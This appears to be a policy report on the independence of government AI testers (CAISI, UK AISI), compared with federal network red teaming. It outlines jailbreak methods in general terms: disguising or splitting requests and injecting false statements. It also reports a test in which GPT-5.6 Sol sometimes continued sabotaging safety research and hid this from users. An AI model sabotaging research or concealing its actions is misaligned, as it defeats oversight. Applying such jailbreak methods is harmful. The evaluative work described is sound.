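# Can government testers of frontier AI models be independent if they also advise on deployment?

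## Who tests, who advises and who decides

Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, with permission, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Governments have long used red teams to test their own computer networks. In the past few years, government bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom have begun to use the same method on frontier AI models, the most capable models of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often before public release. The testers check whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a power company's computers, and whether a user can get around the safeguards that should prevent it. They report the flaws to the developer, who can fix them. In the United States, some of the offices involved also have a say in which models the government restricts, who gets early access and when. Whether their tests can still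 count as independent is an open question, and it took on much more practical importance in June 2026.

On 9 June Anthropic released a model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, and a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small group of partners. Three days later the US government put both under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them. It did so in response to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone.

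*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is Anthropic's account of what came next. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a small AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests), "working closely with the government". The classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic writes that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". On 30 June the government lifted the controls. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his team had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

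Officials helped with the repair, CAISI tested it, and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, announced its approval of the model. The same department had issued the export controls. This doesn't show that the test was lenient. In Anthropic's own checks, every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the original alarm was out of proportion and CAISI may simply have reported what it saw. But outsiders have little evidence for judging the test, because they learned the result from the company, which wanted its product back, and the tester's own department had imposed the restrictions and needed a way to end them.

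### Five roles

The Fable 5 episode ran together five jobs: setting the standard, testing, repairing, advising and deciding.

Setting the standard means deciding in advance what counts as too dangerous or safe enough. Nobody had done this for jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic complained afterwards that neither developers nor governments had an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, and it began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They propose scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how little effort it needs and how easily someone could obtain it. These criteria are sensible, but they come from companies whose own products would be judged by them.

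An assessor is the person or body that tests a system and reports what it found. The report should contain findings, such as how often a particular attack worked under particular conditions.

Repairing starts when the tester helps to fix a flaw, even if the help is slight. In July 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites on a user's behalf, and demonstrated an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws after CAISI reported them, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a third-party summary of OpenAI's post. Testers who only report a flaw have little stake in the patch, but they have more if they work with the engineers designing it.

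A test might find that an attack works half the time. To turn that finding into advice, such as holding the model back for two weeks, someone has to judge how much harm is tolerable and weigh the downsides of a delay, which no red team measures. CAISI's reported view that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong falls somewhere between a finding and advice.

Finally, deciding means making the release decision, the choice of whether, when and to whom to make a model available. Officially, American companies make it themselves, but practice is less clear. In June 2026 the Trump administration pushed OpenAI to give its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved organisations at first. CAISI ran more tests, and in July an unnamed source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. A White House official objected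 that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI's spokesperson said in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6* that approval was not technically necessary, but that the White House had signalled that it was comfortable. This may have been only advice, but such advice is hard to ignore, because two weeks before OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 the same government had in effect taken a competitor's model off the market.

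### The bodies that hold them

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It did most of its work as CAISI, so this report uses that name. Developers give it models under voluntary agreements, often with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according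 to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

CAISI also helps write the tests and the rules. Scale AI, a private company, built a 600-question chemistry benchmark with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the benchmark as a new tool for government evaluators.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency within the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). It intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of models with strong cyber abilities (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the NSA's director determines which models are "covered frontier models", meaning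 that they pass a classified threshold of cyber capability.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and can issue directives that civilian agencies must follow. In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and CAISI jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' controls during training or testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

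The two White House offices that matter most are the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cyber policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which serves the President's science adviser. Neither is a testing body. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, took part in the GPT-5.6 review along with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company made "many changes" during those talks, so the talks seem to have covered more than the launch date.

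The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers. It works under voluntary agreements, and Britain has no major AI developer of its own, a weakness that The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out.

| Body | Sets the standard | Tests models | Helps repair | Advises | Decides |
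|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary practices and benchmarks | Yes, before and after release | Yes, reports flaws to developers | Its results feed into talks on release | No |
| NSA | Classified cyber benchmark, with Treasury and CISA | Expected under the order | Through a clearinghouse for software flaws | On which partners get early access | Which models are "covered", not their release |
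| CISA | Shares in the benchmark | Mainly tests networks | Through the same clearinghouse | On which models are "covered" | Directives to civilian agencies, not release |
| White House offices | Consulted | No | No | Yes | Not formally |
| UK AISI | Contributes to international standards | Yes | Yes, reports flaws to developers | Informs British ministers | No |

The entries for the NSA and CISA are based mostly on the wording of the order, and it is much less clear how the work is done in practice. The administration finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, says the order leaves unclear how the technical work is divided, including who should develop the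 benchmark.

CAISI has a part in four of the five roles, but the order does not name it in the one formal determination. The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA about which models are covered, but need not consult anyone from Commerce. NIST is, however, consulted on the design of the benchmark. CAISI's influence is therefore greatest in informal talks like those over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, where no published rule defines the purpose of its tests.

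### Two meanings of accreditation

The word "accreditation" is ambiguous in this field because two professions use it differently. US officials long used it to mean permission to run a federal computer system, which is now called "authorization". An assessor tests the system's defences, then a senior official, the authorizing official, reads the results, accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf and allows the system to operate. Among laboratories, accreditation means formal recognition that a testing body is competent to carry out a particular kind of test. A crash-test laboratory can be accredited in this sense without ever approving a car. A proposal to "accredit" AI testing could therefore mean either that somebody approves models or that somebody checks the testers.

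Permission to run a model on government networks is also separate from its release to the public. An authorizing official answers for one system, with known users and data, and can switch it off. No official has that responsibility for a model on public sale, and Executive Order 14409 expressly gives no authority for a mandatory licence. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models without formal limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, CBS News reports, and a federal judge later blocked the restrictions. The dispute was about use inside government, and ordinary customers kept their access until export controls cut it off in June.

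### Independent of whom?

When CAISI announced new testing agreements in May 2026, its director at the time, Chris Fall, said that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI, but he did not say independent of whom. ABC News calls CAISI an independent division of the Commerce Department, which is puzzling because a division is part of its department. Independence is freedom from ties that could sway a tester, and a tester can be free of one party while depending heavily on another. Four ties matter for government testers of AI: those to the developer, the decision-maker, political superiors and the tester's own earlier work.

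CAISI and UK AISI are publicly funded, so they don't depend on client fees as commercial auditors do. But they still depend on developers, who can stop giving them models to test. Anthropic has promised US evaluators earlier access, staff to work alongside them and "a significant compute allocation" for government tests and research. Any tester would want this support, but receiving it also gives the tester something to lose.

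A tester is independent of the decision-maker if the decision-maker cannot shape its findings and it has no stake in the outcome of the release decision. CAISI lacks this independence whenever the Commerce Department decides, as with Fable 5. UK AISI has it almost automatically, because decisions about American models are made in the United States, but being outside the country also limits its access to those models. In September 2026 UK AISI wrote that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and The Indian Express mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was finished.

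Political superiors control a tester's budget, jobs and right to publish, whether or not they decide anything about a particular model. The Commerce Secretary is always CAISI's superior but only sometimes a decision-maker. These roles are separate, though easily confused, since a minister with no say over a release can still suppress an awkward report about it. CAISI's lines of command are also changing. According to ABC News, its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a reported plan to transfer three senior officials there.

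The remaining tie is self-review, which means judging one's own work or advice and needs no outside pressure. Someone who proposed a fix and then tests it knows where it is strong, and would have to admit a mistake to fail it. Fable 5 may or may not be an example, because Anthropic credits "the government" with help on the new classifier and CAISI with testing it, but does not say whether the same people did both. If different people did, it was not strictly self-review, but the same government was still checking a repair it had helped to make.

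Independence does not guarantee impartiality, which is the absence of bias in the work, or competence, which is the ability to do the work well. A retired engineer with no ties to any company or government would be independent, but her report would be worthless if she were certain that every AI model is dangerous and had never tried to break into one. The Amazon researchers had the skill but were not independent of the developer, because Amazon offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service and is a partner in Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shares Mythos 5. They still wrote up the flaw, and their report took a business partner's flagship product off the market for more than two weeks.

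## How red teams test federal networks and get flaws fixed

Government red teams were breaking into federal networks long before they tested AI models, and the US rules for that work separate several of the jobs that were combined in the case of Fable 5. In 2023, for example, a CISA red team spent about eight months testing a large civilian agency. CISA did not name the agency, but in July 2024 it published a detailed account of how the team got in, who noticed and what the agency repaired.

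CISA calls this type of operation SilentShield. The team first attacks without warning, imitating hackers who work for a foreign state, and tries to stay hidden for months. Then it reveals itself and works with the people it has been attacking.

### Permission and ground rules

Breaking into a network without authorisation is a crime, so a red team needs clear authority before it starts. Federal law lets CISA look for weaknesses in federal systems "with or without advance notice to or authorization from agencies". The agency therefore could not refuse the test, and CISA did not need to stay on good terms with it to be allowed back. CISA has no such power outside the federal government. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a red team attack on a critical infrastructure organisation that had asked for the test. CAISI's access to AI models is more like this second case, since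 developers provide them voluntarily.

Red teams also work under rules of engagement, which set the limits of an attack. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards for federal systems, covers these rules under penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses. All parties agree to the rules before the test begins, and the rules can include requirements for protecting any private information the testers find.

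Red teams agree tests in advance but can still surprise defenders by working with trusted agents, a few insiders who know about the operation and keep it secret from the defenders. On military networks, a Department of Defense instruction (DoD, 2024) requires trusted agents to sign a nondisclosure agreement and forbids them to reveal when an attack begins or which machines it targets. Defenders who see something suspicious can still ask whether it is part of the test, a check known as deconfliction, because a real intruder may turn up during the exercise.

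### The attack

The team began in early 2023 by exploiting a web server that the agency had failed to patch for three months. This gave it control of one part of the network, which ran on the Solaris operating system. It could not get from there into the agency's Windows network, so it sent deceptive emails to employees who regularly dealt with the public, and one employee set off a malicious program. The team then found a list of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. Two of the accounts it later used had passwords more than eight years old.

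The team eventually gained control of the whole Windows network, including the agency's most sensitive servers. It then used the agency's links with other federal organisations to reach a machine in one of them. According to CISA, ordinary assessments rarely test such routes, partly because different organisations own the networks and legal agreements hinder testing.

A bug caused one of the team's tools to send out eight gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's security products did not flag it. After meeting its first goals, the team switched to a wider range of tools, including some typical of less skilled attackers, to see whether anyone would react. It left the system logs in place so the defenders could later work out what had happened.

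The tested agency had plenty of warnings during this phase, although CISA's summary describes the red team as undetected throughout. The agency's security software caught several of the team's tools, including the program in the first deceptive email, but staff did not always read the alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on the Solaris servers, but the security operations centre, the unit responsible for spotting intrusions, knew nothing about it. An automated scan for missing patches would have found the vulnerable web server but not the much larger problem, which was that nobody put the warnings together.

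### Telling the defenders

The team promptly told the trusted agents about the unpatched server after using it to get in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch. Working attack code for the flaw appeared in a popular public hacking toolkit about two weeks after the break-in. CISA also found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw, although it does not say on whose network.

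The security operations centre heard about the operation only after five months. Until then, it had not asked CISA about any suspicious activity and did not appear to be investigating.

Waiting that long is risky because a real intruder could have used those old passwords in the meantime. But if the team had announced itself in the second week, the agency would have learned that it had missed a patch and very little about whether it could notice an intruder. CISA compromised by immediately reporting the flaw that anyone on the internet could have used, while keeping the wider operation secret.

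### Three months of joint work

For the last three months, the team met weekly with the agency's senior technical staff, its administrators and the security operations centre. It advised the defenders on where to look and how to read the evidence, but left them to find the machines it had entered and the files it had planted.

This was slower than giving them the answers, but there was a good reason. After finding one of the team's programs, the defenders had written a rule to detect it. The rule found several similar programs but missed all six of the team's other toolkits. The agency's staff were also used to in-house red teams whose methods they knew, and CISA's unfamiliar methods got past nearly all their detection rules. An outside tester is therefore useful even if the in-house team is honest, because defenders can learn to catch one team without getting much better at catching anyone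 else.

By this stage, as well as testing, CISA's staff were proposing new ways to detect intruders, helping to correct firewall errors and reorganise part of the network, and evaluating the agency's improvements. CISA reports "measurable improvements in response times" but does not publish the measurements, and its staff were judging progress they had helped to bring about. That casts little doubt on the findings about the original weaknesses, which the team had demonstrated by breaking in, but the claims of improvement deserve more caution.

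### Findings, repairs and retests

CISA's account contains 16 findings. Six concern weak barriers and monitoring, three logs, three how the agency organised its staff, and four its habit of looking only for attacks it already knew. Some findings are technical. For example, most of the agency's machines could connect to a wide range of outside addresses. Others are about management, such as the security operations centre being unable to update its own detection rules quickly because responsibility for the tools was split among several IT teams.

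One finding was that the agency's forensics team had described the first break-in on the Solaris servers in its incident report but had not adequately documented how far the attackers could spread. Managers who relied only on that report would have thought the problem much smaller than it was.

CISA matches the findings with recommended repairs, and the agency had carried out a fair number of them by the time of publication:

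- It removed more than 30 per cent of its service accounts (accounts that software uses to log in), which it judged unnecessary, and changed more than 85 per cent of service-account passwords.
- It shut down clusters of servers and rebuilt them from scratch, because they had too many faults to repair one by one.
- On the Solaris servers it changed passwords, removed old access keys and tightened permissions.
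- It set up new processes to stop servers from making unusual connections to the internet.

The agency had not finished other work. It was still "looking into" better use of its identity management system and planned more monitoring of its most sensitive servers.

The last step is to test the repairs. This is easy for a changed password, since a tester can try the old one. It is harder for detection, because defenders who catch the same attack the second time may have learned only what that attack looks like. A fair retest needs new methods and preferably new people. CISA recommends a cycle in which an organisation picks one attack technique, tries it against its defences, studies the result, makes adjustments and moves on to the next. But CISA's account describes the tested agency's changes and no second covert attack on the repaired network, so it is unclear whether an equally good team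 could get in again.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

No agency can fix every flaw at once, so under federal rules an authorizing official, not the tester, decides whether a system may run with known flaws. In NIST's process, the assessor checks whether the system's safeguards work as intended and writes a report. The organisation that runs the system then draws up a plan of action and milestones, which lists the weaknesses and planned repairs. The authorizing official receives both documents and the system's security plan before making the decision.

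Suppose an assessor finds a weakness in an agency's payroll system that will take six months to repair. Switching the system off would leave thousands of people unpaid. The authorizing official might let it run with extra monitoring until the repair is finished, accepting the risk on behalf of the agency and anyone else a break-in could hurt. NIST requires her to be a federal employee and makes her accountable for the result. The assessor has no reason to understate the weakness, because describing it accurately does not commit him to shutting the system down.

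The separation isn't complete, however. Before the assessor starts, the authorizing official, or someone acting for her, must approve the assessment plan, which covers what the assessor will test and how. The person who makes the decision therefore also has some control over the evidence.

NIST's companion guide, SP 800-37, covers the wider process of managing a system's risk, including the assessment and authorization steps. The Pentagon uses the same documents, and CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), which maps the department's cyber rules, lists both.

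### What counts as an independent assessor

NIST defines an independent assessor as one who makes an impartial assessment, free of actual or perceived conflicts of interest. The conflicts can concern the building, running or management of the system, or the judgement of whether its safeguards work. NIST gives four things that assessors must not do:

- create a mutual or conflicting interest with the organisation where they carry out the assessment
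- assess their own work
- act as managers or employees of the organisation they serve
- act as advocates for the organisation that hired them

The same standard applies to independent penetration testers. CISA's team was well placed to meet it during the covert attack, since it had neither built the network nor run it. The team would have been in a weaker position if the agency it tested had then asked it to certify the detection methods it had proposed, because it would have been assessing its own work. NIST's rule did not strictly govern the operation, since it covers assessments that an agency arranges and excludes audits by external bodies. But a cautious agency could still use the rule to decide when to bring in a different assessor.

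An assessor who is independent in this sense can come from another part of the same organisation. In a small agency, or one whose structure leaves no alternative, the assessor can belong to the system owner's chain of command, as long as independent experts carefully review the results. grokify's *CA*, a copy of NIST's text arranged by level of protection, lists the requirement among the controls that start at the moderate level, so it does not apply to every system. FedRAMP, a separate programme for cloud services, has its own rules for assessors.

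The authorizing official decides how much independence a system calls for and whether a particular assessor has enough of it. There is a sensible case for this, because she has to answer for the risk, and a soft test could leave her responsible for a disaster she had no warning of. But she also oversees the system's budget or is responsible for the work that depends on it, and may badly want it to go live. Under pressure to meet a deadline, she could decide that a friendly assessor is independent enough.

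NIST offers some protection against this. One sign that a contracted assessor is independent is that the system's owner was not directly involved in the contract. An agency can also have two or more officials authorize a system jointly, including at least one from another organisation, which makes it harder for one person to decide the matter because of a deadline. NIST presents joint authorization as optional, though, and recommends it mainly for connected systems and those whose information has several owners.

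### How military red teams qualify

The Department of Defense has many red teams, and a clumsy one could damage a working military network, so the department vets them. Under a 2024 DoD instruction, the NSA certifies each team after evaluating whether it can imitate an adversary and operate with minimal risk to the network. The NSA then sends a recommendation to US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in cyberspace, which accredits the team. Accreditation formally recognizes the team and permits it to operate across the department's networks.

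An older DoD directive had already told the NSA's director to set up a certification programme for red teams. The agency is an obvious choice because it breaks into foreign networks and knows how skilled attackers work. But the NSA also has its own red team, which must meet the standard the agency sets, and under the 2024 instruction it must help other parts of the department fix the flaws that red teams find. Cyber Command's separate decision provides a check, and the department's chief information officer rules on disputes over certification and accreditation.

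Even an accredited team needs authorizing officials to give it access to particular systems for particular events. This differs from CISA's power over civilian agencies, because a military official who would rather not know about a weakness has at least some chance of keeping the testers out.

How much secrecy a red team needs depends on the job. When it tests equipment that the military is still buying, it can work openly with the people responsible for that equipment. On a live network, only the trusted agents know what the team is doing. In a training exercise, the team plays the enemy, and the organisers control the pace so that the trainees learn.

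### Findings that nobody fixed

Red teaming helps little if the flaws stay open after the team has left. In March 2020, the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), examined in *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) whether red teams and the organisations they test had corrected the problems from an earlier audit. Defense One (2020) reported that the inspector general had found eight years earlier that flaws often went unrepaired after red teams reported them, and still considered the department's approach haphazard. The Joint Staff, which supports the most senior US military officer, agreed to revise its rules so that organisations would have to deal with these flaws and report what they had done.

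One recommendation was for US Southern Command, which runs military operations in Central and South America and the Caribbean. The inspector general told its commander to rank every unrepaired flaw from red-team reports by risk and to act immediately on the worst. Any whose risk he could not reduce immediately had to go into a plan that the command had approved. NIST's rules already call for nearly the same from any system's owner.

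DoD OIG's entry on a federal oversight website still lists that recommendation as open, along with three others from the same audit. The other three cover how many red teams the department needs and how to staff them, what training their members should have, and what basic tools the teams need. A recommendation can stay open after an organisation has finished part of the work, or while it waits for the inspector general to accept it. Still, four open recommendations are a poor result, because this audit was meant to check whether people had acted on the previous one.

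The backlog went well beyond red-team findings. DoD OIG's *Summary of Reports and Testimonies Regarding Department of Defense Cybersecurity* counted 330 open cybersecurity recommendations at the end of September 2019, some dating back to 2011. By August 2020 DoD OIG counted 459, a rise of 39 per cent in eleven months. It also counted 1,710 open notices about information technology from the department's financial audits. The department was therefore receiving recommendations faster than it was closing them, although a busy year of auditing can raise the totals even while repairs continue. Because these recommendations and notices came from auditors, the totals don't measure how many red-team findings remained unrepaired.

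The 2024 instruction was partly a response to the 2020 audit, as Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024) explains. After a test, the organisation must now write a plan for how and when it will correct the findings. It must document whether it repairs each flaw, reduces the danger or accepts the risk. Its assessment reports go to the department's chief information security officer and to the units that defend the networks, so that someone else can confirm the repairs work. Cyber Command helps run a process that tracks the findings until they are resolved.

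The instruction also requires a way to direct repair money to the highest risks. This may matter as much as the tracking, because proving that a server is vulnerable does not give its owner the staff or budget to replace it. Red teams cannot withhold a network's permission to operate. If they could, owners would probably fix flaws faster, which is a serious practical argument for giving testers a say in the decision. But the testers would then share responsibility for keeping a military command or a payroll running, and they would have to consider that when writing their reports.

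### Why independence is easier on a network

A federal red team and the owner of the network it tests both want to keep intruders out. The owner may dislike the embarrassment and the cost of repairs, but gains nothing from leaving a password unchanged for eight years. CISA has no product to sell and no launch date to meet, so it loses little by reporting that it took over the whole network.

It also helps that CISA's team did not have to accept the risk it found. It could report that the agency's most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection without having to defend an earlier decision to let them run or decide whether to disconnect them.

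Many of the results are also easy to check. A red team can make mistakes, or be too kind in judging a repair it helped with, but another team with no stake in the outcome can later attack the same network.

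## How government testers examine frontier models and help repair them

Testers of AI models follow much the same steps as CISA's red team did. They get access to the model, attack it, report what they find, help repair it and ideally test it again. But CAISI and UK AISI cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees.

### The agreements

CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, and their agreements already covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST announced then that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

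Under the brief public terms, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, do research with the developers and test in classified settings. NIST wants the agreements to help both sides share information, encourage "voluntary product improvements" and show the government what the models can do. Repair was therefore part of the arrangement from the start. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many evaluations took place before a launch or led to a repair, so the total is a poor measure of CAISI's effect.

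NIST also did not say how early a developer must hand over a model, what happens if CAISI finds a serious flaw the day before launch, or who controls the results. Control of the results matters a great deal for independence. A developer could reasonably ask to review a report before publication, because a careless one might reveal trade secrets or give readers a working attack, but a right to veto or rewrite the report would be much harder to defend. The announcement mentions neither right, so it is unclear whether the agreements include them.

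Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website about the new agreements and didn't explain why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The standards CAISI tests against are also unclear. Devin Lynch, a former official at the Office of the National Cyber Director, wrote on LinkedIn that CAISI should "define, and publish, what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

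### What the testers get to see

Government testers try to find out what a model could do for somebody who got past its safeguards, and how hard those safeguards are to get past. Developers supply versions with weakened safeguards so that testers can study the model's abilities, but testers need the complete system to test the safeguards themselves.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave government testers versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer of defence. Anthropic also gave them prototypes of new safeguards, descriptions of the design, a record of known weaknesses and the detailed rules on what the models must refuse.

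Anthropic even let them see the scores that its classifiers gave each message. With the scores, a tester can see that a new wording came closer to getting through, while an ordinary attacker sees only that the request failed. Security specialists call this partial view of a system's internals "grey-box" access. It makes testing much faster, though it can turn up flaws that an outsider would be unlikely to find.

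Some tests take place in classified settings, presumably because the questions would be dangerous or would reveal what the government knows. Officials from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. Secrecy lets testers ask better questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the testers reached their results.

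UK AISI also tests how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. In 2026 it examined whether GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that UK AISI found no confirmed case of the model starting sabotage unprompted. When the testers placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it actively continued in about 1 per cent of runs. In 76 per cent of the runs where it continued, it discussed the sabotage in its private reasoning but did not tell the user. It also showed signs of knowing that it was being tested in 9 per cent of the mid-sabotage runs, so the low rate of sabotage may not hold in ordinary use.

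### Repairs in 2025

The clearest example of a repair is ChatGPT Agent. CAISI learned how the system worked partly through early access, then attacked the released version and found two flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), these could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

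CAISI at first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections stood in the way. Its team then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, which produced the attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Its account does not mention a retest by CAISI, though CAISI may have done one.

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse took much longer. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, UK AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers. Some of the flaws were simple gaps in the set-up that let harmful material in or out unchecked.

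UK AISI looked in particular for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. By the end of the testing, it judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded. The ban is a prediction because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers.

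Anthropic had both institutes test the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. The testers got past early versions by adding false statements to a conversation, and Anthropic patched the weakness. They also disguised harmful requests with codes or split them into innocent-looking pieces, and Anthropic improved its detection in response. One universal jailbreak was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. This was probably the better repair, but a new design can have new flaws, and earlier test results may no longer apply to it. Anthropic kept sending the testers newer versions, but it does not say how long repairs took or whether the testers tried to break each one.

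Almost everything public about these tests comes from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced the results but referred readers to the two companies' blogs for the details, as did UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for publishing embarrassing details, but they also chose which ones to publish.

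### Repairs in 2026

In April 2026, UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then made several updates, according to the model's system card. But the version UK AISI received for the retest had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

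OpenAI released the model anyway. Its card also describes campaigns by other outside testers, and the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks found in those campaigns that OpenAI had verified. For the flaw that UK AISI found, readers have only OpenAI's statement that it updated the safeguards.

UK AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6, which was released in July. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours, and some worked on long hacking tasks. Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, but the jailbroken GPT-5.6 seemed to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks. By launch OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the reported attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

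Four private organisations tested the same safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. Its wording about UK AISI's findings is weaker. OpenAI also reports that one universal jailbreak from its own automated red teaming succeeded on 10 per cent of benchmark tasks at first and on none after further repairs. This is good evidence about that one attack, but UK AISI's results suggest that a skilled team could soon have found another.

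Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several flaws found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. Limited funding may be part of the reason. A government loan has raised CAISI's funding to about $15 million this year, but CAISI still has less than a third of UK AISI's staff. However, developers write the system cards, so CAISI could have reported flaws that the companies left out.

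By September, OpenAI was doing much of the retesting itself. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own rules, it reran old jailbreaks to check that the repairs still held. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a round-the-clock team to handle new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the old jailbreaks did not produce working exploits and that the company found and mitigated some new jailbreaks. Four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

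The card's section on jailbreak testing does not include a government test of the safeguards. OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies on testing Astra's capabilities, but such tests do not show whether its safeguards hold. For a model this capable, a published retest by UK AISI or CAISI would have been valuable, especially after UK AISI had broken the previous model's safeguards in every round.

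### What testers need from developers

The failed retest of GPT-5.5 shows how much a tester depends on the developer's technical help. OpenAI sent the wrong configuration, not necessarily on purpose. The institute could not build its own copy, and the launch went ahead without its verification. A smaller gap in access affected the sabotage tests on GPT-5.6. UK AISI could read that model's full reasoning but not that of the two older models it used for comparison, so it could not be sure how much had changed.

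Developers also influence what counts as a failure. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for the GPT-5.5 test, and its policies defined the biological misuse that UK AISI looked for in 2025. Using a company's rules is convenient, and the company knows them best, but a safeguard can enforce those rules perfectly and still allow something dangerous if the rules permit it. A government tester therefore needs its own list of harms in addition to the company's rules, which is one reason for CAISI to say what it tests for.

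The time testers have also limits what they can find. A short test will catch a jailbreak that takes six hours to find but miss one that takes six weeks. The private testers of GPT-5.6 got access on 3 June, about five weeks before the system card came out. OpenAI gives no comparable dates for UK AISI.

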